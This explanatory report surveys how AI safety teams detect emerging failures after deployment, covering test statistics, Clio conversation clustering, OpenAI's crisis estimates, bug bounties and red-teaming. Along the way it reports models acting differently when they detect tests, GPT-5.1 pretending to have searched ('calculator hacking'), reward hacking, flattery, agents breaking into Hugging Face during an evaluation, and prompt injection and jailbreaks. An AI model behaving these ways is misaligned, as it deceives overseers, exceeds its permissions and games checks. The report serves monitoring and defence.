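# How AI safety teams detect emerging failures in deployed systems

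## What is an emerging failure, and why do tests before release miss some?

AI developers test a system before releasing it, but some failures appear only once people use it. Developers' safety teams, outside researchers and government institutes try to notice these failures early enough to limit the harm. They collect records of what a system does, decide which odd behaviors to investigate, and work out what causes them.

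### Basic terms

A *deployed system* is an AI model and the software around it, once the public or a company's staff use it or once it acts on live infrastructure during a test or training run. For example, a shop's customer-service chatbot includes the model, the shop's instructions for it, and the order database it can query. The definition includes test and training runs because a model with network access can do damage before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses a later threshold, counting a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation.

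An *emerging failure* is a harmful or unintended behaviour that nobody had built a test or alert to catch. Suppose a shop's chatbot starts promising refunds to customers who mention a death in the family. The shop had tested the chatbot for rude language and wrong prices, but nobody had thought to test for this.

The shop can look for failures in several ways. An *evaluation* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 typical customer questions, with staff marking the chatbot's replies against the right answers. In *red-teaming*, people or programs deliberately try to provoke failures. For example, an employee might spend an afternoon trying to talk the chatbot into a 90% discount. A *monitor* is an automated check that reads the system's activity and raises alerts, such as a script that flags every conversation in which the chatbot offers money.

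An *incident* is an event in which the system does harm or comes close enough that someone has to respond. Fifty customers arriving with written promises of refunds would qualify. The field has no agreed definition, though. Rao and colleagues found that each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria, and people at their workshops did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security hole.

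### Who looks, and what they can see

Large developers divide this work among several teams. The teams' names and responsibilities differ between companies, but the usual division leaves each team with only a partial view.

| Team | Normally sees | Normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Scores on fixed tasks, for each new model | What users do with the system later; anything without a scoring rule |
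| Red team | Failures its members managed to provoke, and how | How often ordinary users run into the same failures |
| Abuse and threat intelligence | Suspicious accounts, patterns of misuse, news of criminal or state-backed groups | Harm to users who meant no harm themselves |
| Security operations | Logins, permissions, network traffic, server alerts | Whether the model's answers are false or manipulative |
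| Alignment research | Experiments on whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, often with its written reasoning | Most customer traffic |
| Incident response | Logs, messages and timelines for one event | Events that nobody reported |

The approaches in every row could miss the refund problem, because it involves no attacker, no break-in and no question from the test set. Incident responders learn of it only when a customer or an accountant complains.

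People outside the developer also hold much of the evidence. In *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2024) identify four such groups: hosts, who make models available; application providers, who build products on them; users of those products; and people affected by their use. A job applicant rejected by a CV-screening tool is harmed directly but may not know that an AI was involved, and the company that trained the model may not know that anyone uses it for hiring. Stein and Dunlop conclude that even developers, hosts and providers have only partial information, and the same complaint came up at the NIST workshops in the spring of 2025.

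### Rare failures and the rule of three

The most obvious reason tests miss failures is that they cover far fewer conversations than real use does. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use receive billions a day. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of showing it. At 100 million conversations a day, users would encounter it about 100 times daily.

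So what does a clean test prove? Statisticians have a shortcut, the *rule of three*. Suppose that every conversation has the same probability *p* of failing, independently of all the others. The chance that *n* conversations in a row pass is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the highest failure rate at which a completely clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

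Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. Hence *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Ten thousand test conversations without a failure therefore put an upper bound of 3/10,000, or 0.03%, on the failure rate. At 100 million conversations a day, that bound allows up to 30,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the company would need 300 million test conversations without a failure, which is three days of its entire traffic.

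Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their series of keyhole operations.

The bound is an upper limit on the risk, though it is easy to misread as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss 167 patients who received a new contrast agent for medical imaging, none of whom had a serious reaction. Under the rule, the risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Few people would expect the new agent to be that bad. When Winkler and colleagues start from a prior belief centred on the old agent's record and update it with the 167 new cases, they get a best estimate of 0.022% and a 95% limit of 0.11%.

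They also show that a bound that looks cautious can err on the unsafe side. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the doctors take 3/13,000 as the test's false-alarm rate, the chance that she has the disorder is 1.8%. With the authors' best estimate of the false-alarm rate, it is 5.3%. A safety team that applies the same "conservative" bound to a monitor that has made no errors so far will underestimate the chance that its first alert is real.

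The test therefore could not rule out 30,000 failures a day. A team with good records from earlier models can often narrow the range of possible rates, but those records help least with an emerging failure, because nobody has measured its rate before.

### Why real traffic breaks the rule

The derivation requires independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*. Both test sets and real traffic violate these conditions.

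If the 10,000 test conversations come from 100 templates with the names and numbers changed, and conversations from the same template tend to pass or fail together, the test is closer to 100 independent trials. The bound then rises from 0.03% to 3%, or three million conversations a day.

In live use, failures arrive in bursts. One user might find a wording that gets around a safeguard and post it, and thousands copy it. A software update can change the replies everyone gets within minutes. If failures at a rate of 0.03% were independent, there would be 30,000 a day, give or take a few hundred. Because they come in bursts, quiet weeks can precede a day with far more failures than average.

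The probability also varies from query to query. Jones and colleagues measured how often a model misbehaves when it answers the same query many times, and found that much of the risk usually lies in the few queries with the highest rates. The rule would still hold if testers drew their queries at random from real use, but when they write the queries themselves, they may miss those few entirely.

A team can estimate the risk of a specific behaviour even when its tests find no failures. Jones and colleagues fit a curve to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it to predict how risky the riskiest query in a much larger set will be. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method requires the team to name the behaviour in advance, and it assumes that the test queries and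 the real ones come from the same source.

### Tests that do not resemble use

Test writers mostly pick difficult, severe or adversarial prompts, which are useful for stressing a model but are a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, adds that models can often detect that they are being tested.

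Researchers gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py. A model that can spot a test may not behave differently in one. But references to being under evaluation appeared in GPT-5.2's own reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment evaluations, compared with 0.018% in real use. According to the press release for the International AI Safety Report, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

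Williams and colleagues tried to close the gap by simulating the release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Other models then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In the categories that allowed a comparison, when the real rate of a misbehaviour later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. It predicted the rates themselves less well. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

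Its largest error was an underestimate by a factor of 21, which seems to have been caused mostly by differences between the test environment and the live one. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for chat, where the mismatch is largely an engineering problem. It is less encouraging for systems that edit files and send network requests, because a faithful test has to reproduce the state of the world outside the conversation without letting an untested model act on it.

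The rehearsal also covers only the traffic that OpenAI's researchers could use. The ChatGPT study excluded temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, outside software that calls the model directly, the coding product Codex, and every conversation with a file attached. Use keeps changing after release. In the researchers' data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's life than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions during that time make the comparison less reliable.

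### Behaviours nobody thought to measure

The 21-fold error concerned a behaviour that OpenAI was not tracking when it first appeared. In this behaviour, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking", GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. An evaluation for rude, violent or dangerous content would not flag such a reply, and the arithmetic might be correct.

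A larger test of the usual kind would not have helped, because no scoring rule covered the behaviour. A person or program has to read the output without knowing what to look for. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated audit of this kind on a simulated GPT-5.1 release, and it found calculator hacking. This is a single success, in hindsight, with a fairly common behaviour, and they present it as limited evidence.

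Their study of GPT-5.4 shows how often a new misbehaviour could occur without an open-ended audit finding it. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour among about 700,000 sampled items of live traffic. Williams and colleagues counted a behaviour only if it was seen at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. To be detected reliably under those conditions, a behaviour must be common enough to appear about 20 times in the sample on average, compared with three under the rule of three. This gives a threshold of 0.00286%. At 100 million replies a day, a new misbehaviour could occur more than 2,800 times daily and stay below that threshold. The calculation also assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

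Catastrophic failures may be too rare to show up in tests before release. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in every 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. If a new model has a new ability, such as controlling a user's computer, replaying old conversations may never test it, no matter how many the team replays.

### How NIST divides up monitoring

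Because tests leave these gaps, teams have to keep looking for failures after release. Rao and colleagues provide the broadest survey of this work. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the findings into six kinds of monitoring.

| Kind of monitoring | Question | Gaps and obstacles |
|---|---|---|
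| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | No established baselines or thresholds; gradual decline is hard to detect; few reliable reference answers |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs lie scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little research on how people and systems change each other; weak grasp of what users intend |
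| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Few measures of benefit; incident logs miss harm spread thinly over many people |

Other complaints came up in all six. There are no trusted standards for monitoring methods, companies share little about incidents, outsiders cannot see inside the models, and human review does not keep up with rapid rollouts. There is also too little money and too few qualified staff. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly, a more basic problem than any of the technical ones.

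The report records what practitioners said and wrote, and it does not measure how well any monitoring works. Its counts partly reflect who attended the workshop. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security a smaller one. The six categories are also limited for emerging failures, because each begins with a question that somebody already knows to ask. Participants touched on this when they mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get.

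### What remains hard after release

Live use provides the realistic conversations that tests lacked, but the first signs of a new failure are usually faint. Three customers reporting an odd refund may not stand out, for example, if three customers report something odd every week. A team can't investigate every such report and still do its other work, but if it waits for proof it may act too late, as OpenAI learned from the April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

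Teams also interpret new evidence using the explanation they already hold, called their *frame*. If the shop's manager has decided that customers are forging screenshots to get money, the tenth screenshot looks like proof of organised fraud, so it strengthens a mistaken belief that it should have corrected.

Companies also don't have enough reviewers to read every conversation. A reviewer who reads one conversation a minute for eight hours gets through 480. Reading all 100 million conversations from a single day would take more than 200,000 reviewers, so a person usually sees a conversation only if a monitor flags it, a random sample includes it, or someone complains about it.

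## What signals do teams collect from systems in use?

Nobody can read every conversation, so developers rely on channels that pick out a few conversations or summarise many. Seven such channels are common. The times in the table are approximate because each company sets its own schedules.

| Channel | What it can show | Usual speed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Text that resembles a known kind of harm | Seconds | Harms that nobody trained them to recognise |
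| Grouped summaries of conversations | Patterns across many accounts | Days to weeks | Rare events; details that the summaries leave out |
| User reports and ratings | Replies that people noticed and disliked | Minutes for one report, weeks for a pattern | Harm that users enjoy or do not notice |
| Staged rollouts and A/B tests | Differences between an old version and a new one | Hours to weeks | Failures that both versions share; effects nobody measures |
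| Evaluations rerun on the live system | A change in a score since release | At each scheduled run | Behaviour without a scoring rule |
| Infrastructure alerts | Odd logins, network traffic and server errors | Seconds to minutes | False or manipulative text sent over a normal connection |
| Reports from outside researchers | Failures that staff did not look for | Days to months | Anything the reporting rules exclude |

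Most of these channels could also miss the shop's improper refunds. An A/B test, for example, would reveal the problem only if the shop compared refund totals. Some developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but an honest mistake may leave nothing suspicious there.

### Classifiers and infrastructure alerts

A *classifier* is a program that scores how likely a message or reply is to belong to a category, such as sexual content. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the text or alerts staff. Lowering the threshold raises *recall*, the share of real problems that set off an alert, but usually lowers *precision*, the share of alerts that are real problems.

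When Anthropic checked its own classifiers, it found that they missed some concerning conversations and flagged some harmless ones. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) grouped a random sample of 500,000 conversations with the company's model Claude by subject, and had a version of Claude rate how concerning each conversation was. Across the groups, the ratings and the classifiers' flags had a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed sexually explicit text when the user had asked for a translation. They also flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

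The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct. On 200 conversations that staff also rated, Claude's ranking was similar to theirs (a rank correlation of 0.84). However, the comparison can't reveal a harm that both Claude and the classifiers miss.

Infrastructure alerts come from ordinary security software that monitors logins, permissions and network traffic. They matter most for *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, the victim, Hugging Face, detected and stopped the activity, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. The article also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents from tests and real use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company was working through "petabytes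 of agent activity logs". A petabyte is a million gigabytes, and with that much data a company can have a complete record of a failure without knowing about it.

### Ratings, rollouts and repeated tests

When a Claude user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and detaches it from the user's ID before using it. Investigators get the full text, but they can't easily ask the user what went wrong. They also get this feedback only from people who choose to press a button. Users may well give a thumbs-up to a flattering or overgenerous reply.

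In a *staged rollout*, a company releases a change to a small share of traffic before everyone gets it. An *A/B test* assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the results. Suppose each version gets 1% of 100 million daily conversations, and the old version fails in 0.03% of its conversations, or about 300 a day. If failures are independent, chance typically moves that number by about √300, or 17, so 600 failures in the new version would stand out on the first day, provided someone is counting that type of failure.

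Teams can also rerun their evaluations on the live system. This can catch changes in the surrounding software, such as the server bugs that worsened Claude's replies, which Anthropic investigated in 2025, if the test questions are sensitive to them. Outsiders run such tests too. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a startup that tracks 17 risk indicators in frontier models. One of them is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting gaps in the test instead of doing the task. The rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, over 25 scenarios, to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures can be used to compare models, but they don't measure the rate in ordinary use, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios.

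### How Clio groups conversations

People have to name a problem before they can build a classifier or evaluation for it. Anthropic built Clio ("Claude insights and observations") to find patterns that nobody had named. Anthropic's announcement, *Clio* (December 2024), compares the tool to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without identifying them.

Suppose the shop ran Clio on its chatbot's conversations. The process would have four steps.

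1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the customer wanted. Tamkin and colleagues call each such attribute a *facet*. Simple facets, such as the number of messages, need no model. For one customer the answer might be "wants to return clothing after a death in the family".
2. Another model turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called *k-means* then sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns every conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until the assignments settle. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the conversations and their centres.
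3. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster, along with some from other clusters for contrast. It then writes a title and a short summary, such as "Request refunds after a bereavement".
4. The software arranges the clusters under broader headings, in several levels. An analyst can start with a few dozen headings, work down through thousands of clusters, and colour them on a map by language or rate of growth.

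Clio removes private information at four points. The model that describes the conversations and the model that names the clusters both have instructions to leave it out. The software discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. Another model then reads the finished summaries and removes those that still contain private details. In an automated check of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster summaries.

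An analyst's findings depend heavily on the questions asked in the first step. If the shop asks only what the customer wanted, it may get a cluster of refund requests with no sign that the chatbot agreed to them. To see that, it would have to ask what the chatbot promised. Somebody still has to think of that question, even though it is broader than "did it offer improper refunds?"

### How accurate Clio is, and what it found

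Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, whose subjects they knew. Clio sorted 94% of them correctly into 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar number of invented conversations about worrying subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers think this was partly because some of the categories overlapped and partly because Claude is evasive about such material, which affected both Clio's work and the quality of the invented conversations.

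Staff also checked individual steps by hand. Of 200 summaries of real conversations, 96% were accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some of the subjects. In the average cluster, about 3% of the conversations didn't clearly belong.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that the process costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. At that rate, a company with 100 million conversations a day could process them all for about $49,000 a day.

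Clio's clearest successes involve coordinated misuse. In late September 2024, it turned up a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found an automated network producing spam, and removed it. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same complex prompt. Clio also drew attention to accounts reselling access to Claude. Because it clusters conversations by meaning, it caught several cases that a search for matching text would have missed.

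Anthropic also ran Clio after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and again before that year's US elections. Staff used the results to refine their safeguards and remove accounts. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules already prohibited. These cases show that Clio can find undetected misuse, but they are weaker evidence that it can find new faults in the model's replies, because users committed all the violations.

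### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026 and reported on a pilot that opened it to outsiders. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote their own questions and received grouped results from about 250,000 conversations. They studied how people collaborate with AI, how users feel, and how much time coding agents save. Anthropic (2026) says that if such studies reveal rule-breaking, it passes aggregated data about it to its safeguards team.

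Other developers have similar tools. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) distinguishes tools that rely on layers of filters, as Clio does, from Urania, which has formal privacy guarantees.

Anthropic's researchers revise the wording of their questions over several weeks. The outside groups in the pilot couldn't do this because every new dataset needed a privacy review, so they practised on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted them.

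Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how such distortions arise. If a question asks Claude to criticise its behaviour in each conversation and offers no "nothing notable" option, Claude will find something to criticise every time. The instructions for naming clusters also favour titles that clearly describe harm, so a cluster of legal guidance can be titled "uncredentialed legal advice". This bias is useful for finding leads, because readers can dismiss false ones, but it exaggerates how much is going wrong.

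Anthropic adds that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and that its accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to identifying the subject of a conversation. The study did not validate the tool on questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state. A team looking for a new failure would ask those questions, so the 94% accuracy figure is little evidence of how well the tool would answer them. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using clusters only to see what each category contains.

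### How OpenAI measured mental health emergencies

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT's users show signs of a mental health crisis. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company arrived at them. Staff first wrote a guide to each kind of conversation, with examples of good and bad replies. They measured the problem using tests, real conversations and user research, had outside clinicians review the definitions, changed the model, and measured again. The changed model went live on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

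| Signs in the conversation | Users in a given week | Messages | Fall in replies that broke the guide, in real use | Replies that followed the guide on hard test cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77%, 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 50%, 97% |

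For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The categories also overlap, so adding up the rows would count some people twice.

Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, applies the 0.15% to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users and gets over a million people. The 0.07% comes to about 560,000 people. Neither number shows that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since a user base that large will include many people who are already ill.

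OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The difficulty is that false alarms can swamp a rare event. Let *p* be the true share of messages with signs of a crisis, *r* the recall of the detection system, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary messages that it wrongly flags. The share of all messages that it flags is

*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

and solving for the true share gives

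*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

Suppose a system with a recall of 80% flags 0.02% of messages. If it never raises a false alarm, the true share of messages it should flag is 0.025%. If it wrongly flags one ordinary message in 10,000, the true share is half that. At two in 10,000, the true share is zero and every alert is a mistake. By the rule of three, a team would need to test 30,000 ordinary messages without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000. OpenAI gave neither its recall nor its false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how far the published shares might be from the true ones.

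The guide also leaves room for disagreement. Clinicians judging whether a reply was desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. They still found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, an older model. This supports OpenAI's claim of an improvement, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

OpenAI reports how much the rate of bad replies in real use fell, but not the rate itself, which would be the most useful number for judging the harm. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% of crisis conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Readers can't estimate the rate from the hard test cases, because OpenAI picked them for their tendency to produce bad replies.

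In response to this finding, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard tests it will run before releasing each future model. The tests could still miss variants of these problems that the written guide doesn't cover.

### What outside researchers can report

Software companies have long run *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for reporting security holes. AI developers now run similar schemes for their models' behaviour. These schemes draw on people who don't share the staff's assumptions, but the rules of each scheme determine which discoveries reach the developer.

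In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security holes. These include *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and an agent follows them. To qualify, the attack must work at least 50% of the time. This threshold makes reports easy to confirm, but it excludes an attack that works one time in 100, which could still do a lot of damage across millions of agents.

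The scheme excludes *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI handles some of those through separate, narrower contests. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for *universal* jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden question. The program also aims to test whether the company's monitoring detects attacks. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on social media or public forums, where jailbreaks can spread quickly. These jailbreaks must yield information related to biological threats.

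Bug bounties work for conventional security flaws. In *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, Rai describes how researchers at the startup Hacktron AI gained access to an employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code, then reported the flaws through OpenAI's bug bounty. OpenAI fixed them. Such flaws are easy to demonstrate, and someone at the company is responsible for fixing them.

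A strange pattern of behaviour is harder to report. Someone who notices that a chatbot has started encouraging a friend's delusions has no attack to reproduce and may not know what caused the behaviour. OpenAI's rules allow for this kind of report, since the company will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. But the person reporting is unlikely to know the fix. Anyone whose evidence falls short of that standard would still face the uncertainty about where to report bad behaviour that Rao and colleagues heard about at their workshops.

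### Privacy and diagnosis

To find out why a system failed, an investigator usually wants the exact words of the conversation. Those words may include a diagnosis, a company's plans or a confession, and the user may never have expected anyone to read them. Developers handle this conflict by giving staff different levels of access.

At Anthropic, researchers who study general use see only the names, descriptions and sizes of clusters. Tamkin and colleagues explain, however, that safety investigations drop the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and that staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised people may see these results, and designated members of the trust and safety team can read flagged conversations. The analysis excludes organisations that have agreements under which Anthropic retains none of their data.

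Grouping especially hides rare failures. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. In a sample of 250,000, a failure would have to occur in 0.02% of conversations to meet that minimum, even if the algorithm put every instance in the same cluster. At 100 million conversations a day, a failure could occur in nearly 20,000 of them daily without forming a cluster. Safety runs don't apply the minimum, but Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it works by finding what many conversations have in common.

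When researchers can't read the conversations behind the categories, mistakes in the analysis are also harder to catch. Anthropic says this happened in its pilot with errors from badly worded questions. A researcher who sees a cluster called "uncritical sycophancy" can't check whether Claude was flattering people or agreeing with a true statement.

Researchers disagree about how much privacy the grouping provides. Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them, and the team identified none. However, Annamalai and colleagues recovered private details from up to 65% of invented medical chats in a local copy of Clio, and they argue that the audit did not adequately rule out their kind of attack. Their experiment shows that a successful audit of published clusters doesn't guarantee protection against every attacker,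 though it doesn't show that anyone has exposed a real user.

The Imperial team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. A higher minimum will protect small groups of users, but it will also hide failures that affect only those groups. If the shop's chatbot had promised refunds to 40 grieving customers, outside researchers working under a minimum of 50 would never see them as a group, and only someone with permission to read the conversations could find out what the chatbot had told them.

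## How do red-teamers look for failures nobody has listed?

Most of the channels described so far depend on a real user running into a failure first. Red-teamers try to find failures before users do. An employee of the shop could have posed as a grieving customer and exposed in one conversation the refund problem that 40 real conversations left hidden, but only if the employee had thought of testing that scenario.

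### Searching with and without a list

Some red-teamers work through a list of known harms. The shop's list might include insults, wrong prices and leaked addresses. Testers make 50 attempts to provoke each one, count how many succeed, and do the same with the next version of the chatbot. The counts are easy to compare, and the manager can see what the team covered. These tests miss improper refunds because they aren't on the list.

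An open-ended search starts from the damage a system could do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team does this. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. It first asks what the system can do and where people will use it, then works backwards from possible harms to the ways someone could cause them. The same model might help a novelist or summarise patients' records, and a mistake in the records is far more dangerous. The shop's chatbot can offer money, so a team there would ask who might receive money they shouldn't, including both swindlers and honest customers to whom the chatbot is too generous.

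Microsoft's team describes each finding by the system, the *actor* (the person the testers imagined using it), the methods, the weakness that made the failure possible, and the impact. The actor can be an ordinary user who means no harm, and a team that only played attackers would probably miss failures like the refunds.

Open-ended searching matters most when models gain new abilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks, the standard tests that many developers share, measure harms that were already recognised when the tests were written. Because newer models may be more persuasive than older chatbots, the team examined how a criminal might use one. They connected a model to speech software to build a system that could try to scam someone in a spoken conversation. This showed that such a system was feasible, but not how many people would fall for it.

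An open-ended search that finds nothing gives little assurance. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed industry practice and the research literature and concluded that it was unclear what the term "red-teaming" covers. They think the practice can be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A company can announce that it red-teamed a model without saying who searched, for how long or for what. Even with those details, a week of improvised conversations isn't a random sample of real use, so a team that finds no failures can't use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the failure rate.

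### Turning a finding into an evaluation

Suppose an employee gets the shop's chatbot to promise an improper refund. That conversation shows that the failure can happen, but the shop needs a repeatable test to learn whether a repair worked or whether the problem returns in the next version.

1. The employee sends the same messages many times, because a model's replies vary, and records how often the failure recurs.
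2. The team writes down what counts as a failure. "I'll refund you today" clearly does, but the team has to decide about "I'm sure we can work something out".
3. It varies the details, such as the relative who died, the product and the language. It also adds customers who deserve a refund, so that a chatbot can't pass by refusing everyone.
4. A person or another model marks the replies, and staff check a sample of the marks.
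5. The team runs the finished set on every new version. It hides some of the cases from the people making repairs, who might otherwise fix only the cases they can see.

A team working from a list has usually done most of step 2 already, but after an open-ended search, someone often has to define the category of harm from scratch. Microsoft's red team helps define new categories and builds new tests, while the product teams develop the fixes.

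Some evidence suggests that such tests improve behaviour in real use. After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and built evaluations from the observed failures. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. It also worked on the model's alignment and rebuilt its monitoring, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the evaluations.

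### Who does the searching

A team's background affects which failures its members think of. Microsoft set up its red team in 2018, mainly to find conventional security holes and inputs that fool older machine-learning models. In 2021 the team still concentrated on the security of applications. The team later ran more operations to look for harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, and worked with the company's Office of Responsible AI to define those categories.

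One of the eight lessons from Bullwinkel and colleagues is that the human element is important. At the shop, a security engineer might test whether the chatbot reveals other customers' orders. An accountant would be more likely to ask about refunds, and a bereavement counsellor might notice that the chatbot offers money to show sympathy. However, the lessons draw only on Microsoft's experience. To measure the effect of a team's composition, researchers would have to give different teams the same product and compare what they found.

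Microsoft eventually had too many products to test entirely by hand, so its red team built PyRIT, an open-source program that automates parts of the work. Once someone has suggested a test scenario, such as a grieving customer, a program like this can try thousands of variations on it.

### Planting a flaw to test the searchers

If a red team finds nothing, its managers can't tell whether the model is sound or the search was poor. An *auditing game* can distinguish these cases. One group trains a flaw into a model, and other people look for it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used this method with a planted objective in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*.

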